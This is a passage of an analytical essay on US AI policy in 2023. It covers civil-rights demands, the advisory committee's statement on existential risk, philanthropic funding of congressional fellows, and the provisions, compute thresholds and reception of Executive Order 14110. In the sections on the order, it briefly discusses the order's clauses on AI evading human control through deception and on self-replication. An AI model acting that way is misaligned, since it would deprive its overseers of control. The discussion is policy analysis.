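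Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal called for a binding AI Bill of Rights in a letter to Biden on 11 October (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). Four other senators and ten other representatives signed it, all of them Democrats. They described the case of a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police had arrested for carjacking because of a false facial-recognition match. It was the sixth known case of its kind in the United States, and all six people arrested were Black.

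The lawmakers were more specific than the groups about purchasing. Under their proposal, a vendor would have to get an independent impact assessment before an agency bought a service that relied on an algorithm. The requirements would apply to anyone who took federal money, including state and local governments.

They were more flexible about timing and scope. They would accept a later executive order if Biden couldn't include the principles in this one, and they asked him to apply the principles to law enforcement and national security "wherever possible". That phrase could have allowed many exceptions. The press release from Senator Edward Markey's office omits it and describes a call to cover any use of AI in either field.

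When the order came out on 30 October, Jayapal and Markey applauded Biden and thanked him for including "key principles" from the AI Bill of Rights (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, 2023). A day later, Markey and Representative Sara Jacobs announced another letter, joined by 19 colleagues, this time asking Harris to promote civil rights at the AI summit in Britain (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Ed Markey Urge VP Kamala Harris to Continue*, 2023).

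### A checklist of demands

Readers can check these demands against the text of the executive order.

| Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Make the AI Bill of Rights binding on agencies, contractors and grantees | August and September coalitions; lawmakers, in similar terms |
| Allow no federal use of an AI system until tests show that it is effective, safe and non-discriminatory | August and September coalitions |
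| Exempt neither law enforcement nor national security | August and September coalitions; ACLU; lawmakers, "wherever possible" |
| Require agency plans within 90 days and full compliance within a year | August and September coalitions |
| Direct agencies to write new regulations that carry out the principles | August and September coalitions |
| Direct agencies to plan how they will enforce existing civil-rights law against discriminatory AI | ACLU |
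| Require a search for less discriminatory models | Upturn and co-signatories; ACLU |
| Create a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division | Upturn and co-signatories |
| Limit the data that agencies collect | August and September coalitions; lawmakers |

### Why business groups resisted

Axios reported the main business objections in August. Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre, thought making the principles binding "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness". The Chamber also considered the requirements too burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance on how to implement them.

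The complaint about guidance was reasonable, because OSTP had written the AI Bill of Rights as a statement of principles. A contractor could not tell from an instruction to make systems "safe and effective" which tests to run. But the coalition had already asked OMB to supply the detail, so the dispute was partly about the order in which officials should write the rules. Crenshaw gave Axios no estimate of the cost.

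Crenshaw also argued that making the AI Bill of Rights compulsory would be in "stark contrast" to the White House's introduction of it as a non-binding document. In effect, he was accusing the White House of preparing to break a commitment. The original description did not guarantee companies anything about later policy, although it may have made them less inclined to oppose the principles in 2022. Crenshaw wanted the administration to talk to everyone affected before it decided.

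These objections were about the cost of regulation, not existential risk. The Chamber did not argue that officials should spend their time on bioweapons or superintelligence instead of discrimination, and it would presumably have raised the same objections if nobody in Washington had been worried about extinction.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts, made the clearest official comment on the competition between the two concerns. Congress had provided for the committee in a defence law, and it began advising the president in 2022. In its two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), published in October, the committee held that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

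The wording suited people with very different views. A member could think extinction likely and still agree that the government should act against biased algorithms. The sentence about benefits may have appealed to companies, which had reason to worry that fear of catastrophe would hold back their products. The committee did not call existential risk unreal or say how much attention it deserved.

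NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), an archived web page, lists 25 people who were members that October. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. About half of the members worked for technology companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Seven members were academics. Amanda Ballantyne came from the AFL-CIO, and Janet Haven ran Data & Society, which had signed three of that summer's letters.

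Some members of the committee had written a separate statement for its first annual report, and Data & Society republished the statement as *Member Perspective*. They wanted the committee to base all its work on a framework like the AI Bill of Rights, and considered the report's references to it "insufficient". They added that members' views on governing AI varied and that the public deserved to see the differences.

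The statement on existential risk does not show those differences. It has no signatures, vote count or dissenting opinion, so there is no public sign that any member objected and no proof that everyone agreed. NIST (2025) lists it among the committee's "non-decisional" documents, separately from its recommendations, but the committee may still have voted on it. In February 2024 the committee voted on another document from the same list, and the NAIAC minutes record each member's vote by name. Similar minutes from the committee's only October 2023 meeting, on the 19th, could show whether every member agreed to the statement.

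Other work from the same month shows that the committee had not dismissed catastrophic risk. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) summarises a public hearing held on 3 August, by coincidence the day of the coalition and ACLU letters. It lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that behave unpredictably among possible catastrophic risks. The experts' suggestions included licences for some AI systems and "kill switches" for any that went out of control.

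The committee also reported that experts disagreed about whether any of the risks were existential. It justified treating the two kinds of risk differently on the grounds that near-term harms such as discrimination had already appeared, while long-term risks had not and were therefore more uncertain. That is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each, since a bad enough disaster may be worth preventing even if it is uncertain.

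The day before the October meeting, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, urged the committee to consider the threat that very capable AI could pose to national security. His *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) also discussed how much time remained before AI systems developed extremely dangerous abilities. It was the only written comment for that meeting in NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments*. The committee may have had such arguments in mind, but nothing in its two sentences identifies them as a reply to Larsen.

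In May 2024, the committee's summary of its work, NAIAC (2024), described the statement in almost the same words. It listed the statement beside another strongly supporting Biden's executive order. Members evidently did not think the order neglected existing risks so badly that they had to oppose it.

### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Some critics thought that money was shifting the debate towards extinction risk. On 13 October, Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as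 much good as possible. Many of the movement's members worry about existential risk from AI.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge for government work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes placements of one or two years, mostly for specialists in AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies.

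Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to think tanks. It granted the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for research on advanced AI and biosecurity. It had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It also had connections to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic.

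Bordelon found direct evidence of lobbying for the licensing of advanced AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed allies a licensing plan and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep the document off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

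Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors that couldn't afford to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that might benefit their funder. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the AI Bill of Rights, dismissed the focus on catastrophe as "speculative science fiction".

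Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, Open Philanthropy, denied that it had played an active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He pointed out that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that licensing rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the Horizon fellowship, denied that it had particular policy goals, sent fellows to chosen offices or screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk.

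An August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy complicates Zwetsloot's answer. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that applicants did not need any particular worldview and that the programme valued ideological diversity. The document suggests that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, which is different from requiring fellows to promote them.

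Clark, the Anthropic co-founder on the advisory committee, had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition also weakens the critics' argument that Open Philanthropy was promoting licences to enrich Anthropic. It doesn't answer Stretton, whose concern was about the rules for fellows and did not depend on anyone's motives.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), was less careful. It described the influence as covert, although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. For comparison, it reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon's first group of fellows cost a small fraction of that, but a fellow helping to draft a bill in a senator's office may have more influence than a lobbyist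 hired for the same money.

It is unclear how much the fellows affected legislation, even in Congress, where Bordelon did most of his reporting. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. But Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, and his office described the fellow's role in AI policy as limited. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow worked largely on the law that subsidised computer-chip manufacturing. Blumenthal's spokesman would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

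Civil-rights groups were trying to influence the same people. In late September the ACLU, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a Capitol Hill briefing that Senator Cory Booker attended. Two weeks later he signed the letter by Markey and Jayapal. Raji still thought her side was losing because the other side was better funded and "much more coordinated".

Bordelon's article has less evidence about the White House. He reported that Horizon fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, which would have to carry out parts of any executive order, but he named none in the White House. He identified two former officials with links to effective altruism, Jason Matheny and Alstott. Matheny had overseen policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council and OSTP, and Alstott had worked there with him. By October 2023 Matheny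 was RAND's chief executive and Alstott was on its staff. The article contains no evidence about who was drafting Biden's order or whose advice they were taking.

Venkatasubramanian's main fear was also specific to Congress. He told Bordelon that lawmakers could give technology so little time that "we get one shot", so it was dangerous to use that shot on long-term risk. A president is less constrained because he can issue a second order at any time. Markey and Jayapal had recognised this when they offered to wait for a later order.

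## October 2023: how the executive order worded the two concerns

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It had 13 sections and ran to 111 pages. Section 4 deals with safety and security, including weapons and cyberattacks. Section 7 deals with civil rights, and Section 8 with consumers, patients, passengers and students. Section 10 covers the government's own use of AI, an area where civil-rights groups had asked for binding rules.

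### How the order came together

Biden wanted the executive order finished quickly. He told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, "We can't move at a normal government pace," according to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden and his aides met in the Oval Office to finish the text. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Former president Barack Obama also helped draft the order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

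In the Associated Press account, Biden was alarmed mostly by deception. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. This led him to make labelling AI-generated content a priority. He also wanted to stop criminals from phoning older people in a relative's voice.

Reed also described watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Boak and O'Brien get no closer than this to existential risk. The story is weak evidence about the order's wording, because Reed did not connect the film to any clause.

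The same report describes significant pressure from unions and civil-rights groups, who wanted the policy to reflect harms that were already happening. Venkatasubramanian, who had left government by then, said one of the biggest challenges for federal officials had been what to do about AI in law enforcement, including at the border. That suggests some internal difficulty over policing, but Boak and O'Brien do not report any argument over whether extinction or discrimination should come first.

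### Which concern comes first

In the short statement of purpose that opens *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and "pose risks to national security". He listed present harms first and national security last.

Section 2 sets out eight principles in a different order. The first is that AI must be safe and secure. Under it, Biden listed risks to do with biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. Civil rights is fourth, after innovation and support for workers.

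Biden did not say that the eight principles were in order of importance, and such a ranking would have put visas for foreign engineers, which belong to the second principle, above protection from discrimination. The strongest language in Section 2 is about civil rights. Biden wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity and justice. But agencies had to follow the principles only "as appropriate", so the definitions and instructions later in the order are better evidence of how he balanced the two concerns.

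In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) discussed safety and security first, deepfakes second and rights third. Harris, who introduced him, started with the AI Bill of Rights and the "predictable threats" it addressed, such as algorithmic discrimination and loss of privacy. Neither speaker mentioned human extinction.

### The definitions

Of the 33 definitions in Section 3, the most important for catastrophic risk is that of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

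The order gives three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws in many targets. The third example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

That clause is the closest the definition comes to existential risk, but it doesn't say who would be evading control. It could mean that the model itself deceives the people in charge of it, as in the arguments about loss of control, or that a person uses the model to hide something from a regulator or an employer. Biden could therefore sign the clause without taking a position on whether AI systems would ever resist correction.

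The order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities. This was a sensible precaution, because someone who stole the model's weights might be able to remove the safeguards.

The order has no equivalent definition of algorithmic discrimination, a term it uses in Sections 7 and 10, although OSTP had defined it in the AI Bill of Rights. Section 7 refers repeatedly to "unlawful discrimination", which ties much of the section to existing statutes, whereas OSTP's principles had covered unjustified treatment more generally. Section 7 also mentions "other harms", which officials could still act on, but the order gave them little help in recognising such harms.

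The definition of red-teaming, by contrast, covers both concerns. Its list of flaws includes both "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Section 4.2 determines whether companies had to report both kinds.

### The missing words

A search of the full text for "existential" and "catastrophic" finds neither word. "Extinction" is missing too.

The order plainly covers catastrophic risk, despite the missing word. One subsection is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make such weapons. Its report was to recommend ways of regulating the training, release or use of risky models. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies,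 which advise the government on science.

Much less of the order concerns existential risk. Besides the clause on evading human control, it mentions "self-replication or propagation" among the things companies might test for. It does not mention an AI system that improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating models and asked that the tools assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. He listed nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats for these tools to cover.

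Officials thus put the worst dangers in familiar national security categories, which let them act on bioweapons without settling whether extinction was plausible. Two clauses supported concerns about loss of control, though readers who thought that was science fiction could ignore them.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 contains the order's main new duty for private companies. Biden wrote that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports from developers of potential dual-use foundation models, within 90 days and then on an ongoing basis. Developers would have to describe the following:

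- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protect it from attack
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they are secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done in response

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the test results had to cover four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely resemble the severe risks in the companies' July commitments, but the compulsory list omits societal risks such as bias. The definition of red-teaming allowed NIST to add bias in its guidance, but until then a company could satisfy the order without disclosing anything about discrimination.

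Biden's speech described this duty more strongly than the order did. He said the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 required neither proof of safety nor independent testing. During the interim period, companies had to hand over the results of "any" relevant tests they had conducted, but they did not have to conduct any. The order also did not give Commerce the power to block a model that performed badly in tests.

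James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a company that has to disclose its test results may decide to run fewer tests, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. This perverse incentive exists, at least in theory, but a company that stopped testing for bioweapons would also risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

John Villasenor raised a different worry in *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of short comments by Brookings scholars. He feared that a government database of model weights, security measures and computing clusters would be a target list for foreign spies, and that reports meant to protect powerful models could then help someone steal them.

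### Size on one side, use on the other

Whether a model counts as dual-use depends on what it can do, which is hard to know before training and testing it. Biden therefore left the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and provided a temporary rule based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic steps of arithmetic.

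AI researchers estimate the computation for training a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data, the sum is:

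6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model would just cross the threshold, as would one with half as many parameters and twice as much data. A model with 20 billion parameters is large enough for the definition, but it would need more than 800 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The temporary rule therefore covered far fewer models than the definition might have. A White House spokesperson said the rule would probably apply only to new models, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

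For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. By the same formula, a model with 17 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would reach it. In the order, Biden didn't explain why the thresholds differed, but specialised biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and the higher threshold alone would have missed them.

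The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. A cluster at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they never use a cluster's full theoretical speed.

None of these numbers relates to discrimination. Suppose a county scores applicants for housing aid with a formula that has 50 weights, fitted to a million old records. Fitting it might take less than a trillion operations, which is under a trillionth of the threshold. Yet the county could wrongly turn away thousands of families by using it. The sections on civil rights and on federal agencies apply because of what people do with a system, such as choosing tenants or deciding who gets benefits, regardless of its size.

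Half of the order therefore depends on a model's size and half on its use. Each approach suits its problem fairly well. It makes sense to watch the developer of a model that can help build a weapon, because the model is dangerous wherever someone runs it. Discrimination depends on the decision and the people affected, so it makes sense to watch the employer, landlord or agency. The difference does not by itself show that officials cared more about one kind of harm.

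Both approaches leave gaps. A dangerous model trained with little computing power might never reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Commerce could revise that number. An agency can apply a rule about use only if it knows that someone is using AI, and many of the people in OSTP's examples had not known AI was being used. A general-purpose model that also helped decide benefits could fall under both approaches, but the order did not require Commerce to share the model's test results with the government's civil-rights offices.

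### Require, direct, encourage, consider

The order uses "shall" throughout, but what it tells officials to do varies a great deal. Commerce shall require reports from companies. Under Section 7, the Attorney General shall "coordinate with and support" other agencies as they enforce civil-rights law, arrange for the heads of the federal civil-rights offices to meet within 90 days, and "consider providing" guidance to state and local prosecutors.

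Some instructions in Section 7 are firmer. The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan on how states use algorithms in benefit programmes, covering notice to recipients and appeals to a human reviewer. These measures directly address cases like that of the disabled client in the AI Bill of Rights who lost home care. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements. The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring.

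The wording is weakest on lending. Biden wrote that the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency "are encouraged to consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate", to make lenders check their models for bias "where possible". Either official could ignore this without disobeying the president. Section 8 also encourages independent regulators to consider protecting consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

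Biden's order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider whether to act, but even careful readers described this as a command. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the order "instructs" the FTC to use its rulemaking power. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote that the commission was "directed" to monitor companies more closely.

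The law partly explains the soft wording on discrimination, because independent regulators have some protection from presidential control and the order did not bind them. Biden used the same soft wording in Section 4, where he encouraged these regulators to consider making security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. This suggests that the wording on discrimination did not simply reflect less concern about it.

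But the law does not explain everything. Biden controlled the Department of Labor, and presidents have long used executive orders to impose conditions on federal contractors, as the changing rule about union notices showed. For AI in hiring, he chose guidance instead. He used the government's spending power more forcefully on biosecurity. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA would get a framework for screening customers and orders, and agencies that fund biology research would then require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The civil-rights groups had wanted similar conditions on federal grants and contracts to prevent discrimination.

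Mark MacCarthy made a similar criticism in the Brookings collection. He approved of leaving regulation to specialised agencies, because the risks of AI appear only in particular uses, but thought the order gave them no new powers outside national security. He called the compulsory duties on companies outside that area "pretty slim pickings". His colleague Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thought the president had gone as far as he could and that the remaining problems needed action from Congress.

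The order's strongest protection for rights binds the government and is in Section 10, outside the section called "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights." Biden told OMB to issue guidance within 150 days that would include "required minimum risk-management practices" for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these practices were to include assessing discrimination, giving notice and offering human review of adverse decisions, all drawn from the AI Bill of Rights or NIST's risk framework.

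### Counting the requirements

*By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found 150 requirements in the order. It put 23 of these, or 15%, in a group covering safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction. Another 21 were about hiring AI specialists into government.

The sections differed more in their deadlines. About 90% of the requirements in Section 4 had a deadline, compared with 64% in the section on civil rights and 50% in the sections on workers and privacy. This could matter in practice, because the institute's earlier research found that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, also pointed out that the federal government had struggled to carry out previous orders on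 AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*.

An official who briefed reporters before the signing said the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines, which was only roughly true. The shortest deadlines, 30 and 45 days, were for tasks such as reviewing AI in transport and planning the government's hiring. The civil-rights offices had to meet within 90 days, the same deadline Commerce had to start requiring reports. OMB's guidance on rights was due in 150 days, four months before NIST's guidelines on red-teaming.

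The researchers warned that raw counts give an incomplete picture because requirements vary so much in scale. OMB's guidance, which has many parts and would affect almost every federal agency, counts as one requirement, but a single meeting may also count as one.

The result also depends on how the requirements are grouped. The researchers reached 23 by adding three categories together. In their more detailed breakdown, government hiring and "equity and civil rights" had the most requirements, so someone could use the same data to argue that rights came first.

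Section numbers are also a poor guide to subject matter. Section 4 covers some present harms, including work on labelling AI-generated content and on stopping AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The deadlines for this work help to raise Section 4's 90%. Section 7 includes continuing duties, such as coordinating enforcement, that nobody can finish by a certain date. Some of the gap between 90% and 64% therefore reflects the kind of work involved. The count of requirements also doesn't show how much money or how many staff an agency would give to each.

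### The civil-rights groups' demands

The order included less of what the groups and lawmakers had asked for over the summer and autumn than some of the praise for it suggested.

| Demand | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make the AI Bill of Rights binding on agencies, contractors and grantees | Partly met. OMB had to set minimum practices for agencies, drawing on the AI Bill of Rights, and find ways to align AI contracts with them. Grantees faced no general duty. |
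| Allow no federal use until tests show a system is effective, safe and non-discriminatory | Not met in the order itself, which left the conditions for use to OMB. |
| Exempt neither law enforcement nor national security | Not met for national security. Police use of AI got a report, due in a year. |
| Require agency plans within 90 days and full compliance within a year | Not met. The order set no date for full compliance. |
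| Direct agencies to write new regulations | Mostly not met. Agencies were to write guidance, plans and best practices, and independent regulators were to consider rules. |
| Direct agencies to plan their enforcement of civil-rights law | Partly met, through the Attorney General's coordination and the meeting of civil-rights offices. |
| Require a search for less discriminatory models | Not met. Two financial regulators were to consider making lenders check for bias. |
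| Create a technology office in the Civil Rights Division | Not met. |
| Limit the data that agencies collect | Partly met. OMB had to review the personal data that agencies buy, but no limit followed automatically. |

The two approaches differed greatly on the second demand, for proof before use. Biden discouraged agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI and wanted them to give staff access with safeguards, at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks.

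The groups did even worse on law enforcement. Section 7 directs agencies to prevent discrimination in federal programmes and benefits, but this instruction "does not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement authorities". The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. The report could lead to rules, but it would not prevent wrongful arrests in the meantime.

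The order ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Someone a federal algorithm treated unfairly could use existing civil-rights law but could not sue under the order. The clause also applies to the safety provisions, but the Commerce Department was to enforce those itself. MacCarthy noted that an administration official said the Justice Department would go to court over the companies' reports if necessary.

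### First reactions

Most civil-rights groups welcomed the order anyway. Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, was "gratified" that the administration had taken the groups' concerns seriously. Her statement in the organisation's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) described the order as a way to put the AI Bill of Rights into practice inside the government. Alondra Nelson, by then an adviser to the organisation, praised the order's "careful attention to preserving our rights". Both wanted Congress to do more.

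Wiley's organisation had signed the September letter, which warned that putting the AI Bill of Rights into OMB's guidance would not be enough. Much of what the order gave the groups was an instruction to OMB to write guidance. The order did give that guidance a president's backing, as the groups had requested, and praising it publicly was a good way to stay involved while OMB wrote the guidance. The warm statements are therefore better evidence that the groups were relieved than that they were satisfied with the details.

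Others reacted similarly. The National Fair Housing Alliance called the order "a bold step" against automated bias in *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Cody Venzke of the ACLU, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*, emphasised that the order used existing civil-rights powers against discriminatory AI throughout the government.

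Policing was the main exception. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law praised the safeguards in housing, work and health care, but thought the order did too little about harmful uses by law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. In Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step*, one critic warned that without real limits on the police, the administration would fail to address AI's biggest threats to civil rights.

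People concerned with advanced AI were pleased too. Anton Korinek, an economist who had called for regulation of the most capable models, wrote in the Brookings collection that he would "sleep a little better tonight". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security saw the order as a significant step forward for AI safety (CNAS, 2023).

Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business argued in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) that the executive order addressed almost every imaginable risk, which showed "a failure to prioritize". He wanted officials to deal first with deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud, and to leave "more speculative" existential threats for later. He thought rules for today's AI would also be the best preparation for worse dangers.

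Barrett was right that the order has no ranking. His complaint about existential threats is weaker, since the order barely mentions them. Its binding provisions are about weapons, cyberattacks and the security of models. He has a stronger case on deception. Biden had said that everyone has a right to know when AI has generated or altered what they hear or see, but the order's labelling rules would bind only federal agencies, and companies could ignore the standards.

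Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, by contrast, told Just Security that the order was "primarily a national security order", although it gave work to nearly every federal agency. He was largely right about the parts that compelled private companies to act, but most of the order's 150 requirements were about things other than national security. An essay in The Conversation took the opposite view, arguing that nobody could properly understand the order without its background in civil rights.

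Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice thought the national security exemption was the problem. The guidance the order required from OMB would not apply to AI within national security systems. Biden left the rules for those systems to a separate memorandum, which Patel argued created "huge loopholes". She accepted some adjustment for intelligence work, but thought programmes that affect people so directly should still have to be safe, effective and non-discriminatory. She also found it unclear which systems were exempt. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University said the administration should have released its guidance for the security agencies at the same time as the domestic guidance, or earlier.

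### Whether breadth settled the conflict

Some journalists thought the order's length was a political device. Politico suggested that the White House was trying to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions", in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023). CEPA also saw an attempt to please everyone, from people who compared AI to nuclear weapons to those worried about chatbots and deepfakes. Kevin Roose of the New York Times saw a compromise too, but between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up, rather than between those concerned with existential risk and those concerned with present harms.

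These are judgements about the finished text, and they include no quote from an official admitting that the order was written to placate a faction. One would also expect a long order when dozens of agencies contributed, and the length fits Prabhakar's later explanation that the risks themselves were varied.

By addressing both weapons and discrimination in the same order, Biden rejected the idea that the government could work on only one of them. The text gives no sign that anyone had to give up a provision on hiring bias to make room for one on DNA screening.

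Biden postponed much of the rest, among them several of the hardest questions about rights, including those on police and intelligence agencies. OMB would decide what agencies had to do before using AI on the public. The national security adviser and Reed had until late July 2024 to draft rules for defence and intelligence. Commerce would revise the computing threshold and consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download. The Attorney General's report on criminal justice was due on 29 October 2024, a week before the presidential election.

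The two concerns also still competed for resources. An executive order can't provide money, so this one depended on what Congress appropriated. Biden gave NIST, for example, work on red-teaming for dangerous models, screening of synthetic DNA, privacy protection, and tools to help agencies follow OMB's rules on rights. When NIST's staff ran short of time, someone would have to decide which of these to do first. The new White House AI Council, whose members included both the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Gender Policy Council, could have made such decisions, but the order gave it no rule for setting priorities.

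Postponing decisions was risky because Biden's term would end in 15 months. Barrett and Wheeler both warned at the time that a successor could reverse the order, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

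## November 2023: Vice President Harris's London speech on what counts as existential

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London about which dangers from AI count as existential. The order itself does not use the word "existential". The AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the same day at Bletchley Park, 50 miles away, and Harris joined it the next day.

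Sunak had focused on the most extreme risks. The week before, he had warned of an unlikely case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely", as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid repeating the work of other forums, such as the G7. Many researchers and campaigners suspected he wanted to please technology companies, because talk of superintelligence could distract politicians from writing laws about existing problems.

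The day before the speech, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) quoted a White House official who acknowledged that many people wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats". Harris would argue that governments also had to deal with harms "happening here and now".

### The argument in order

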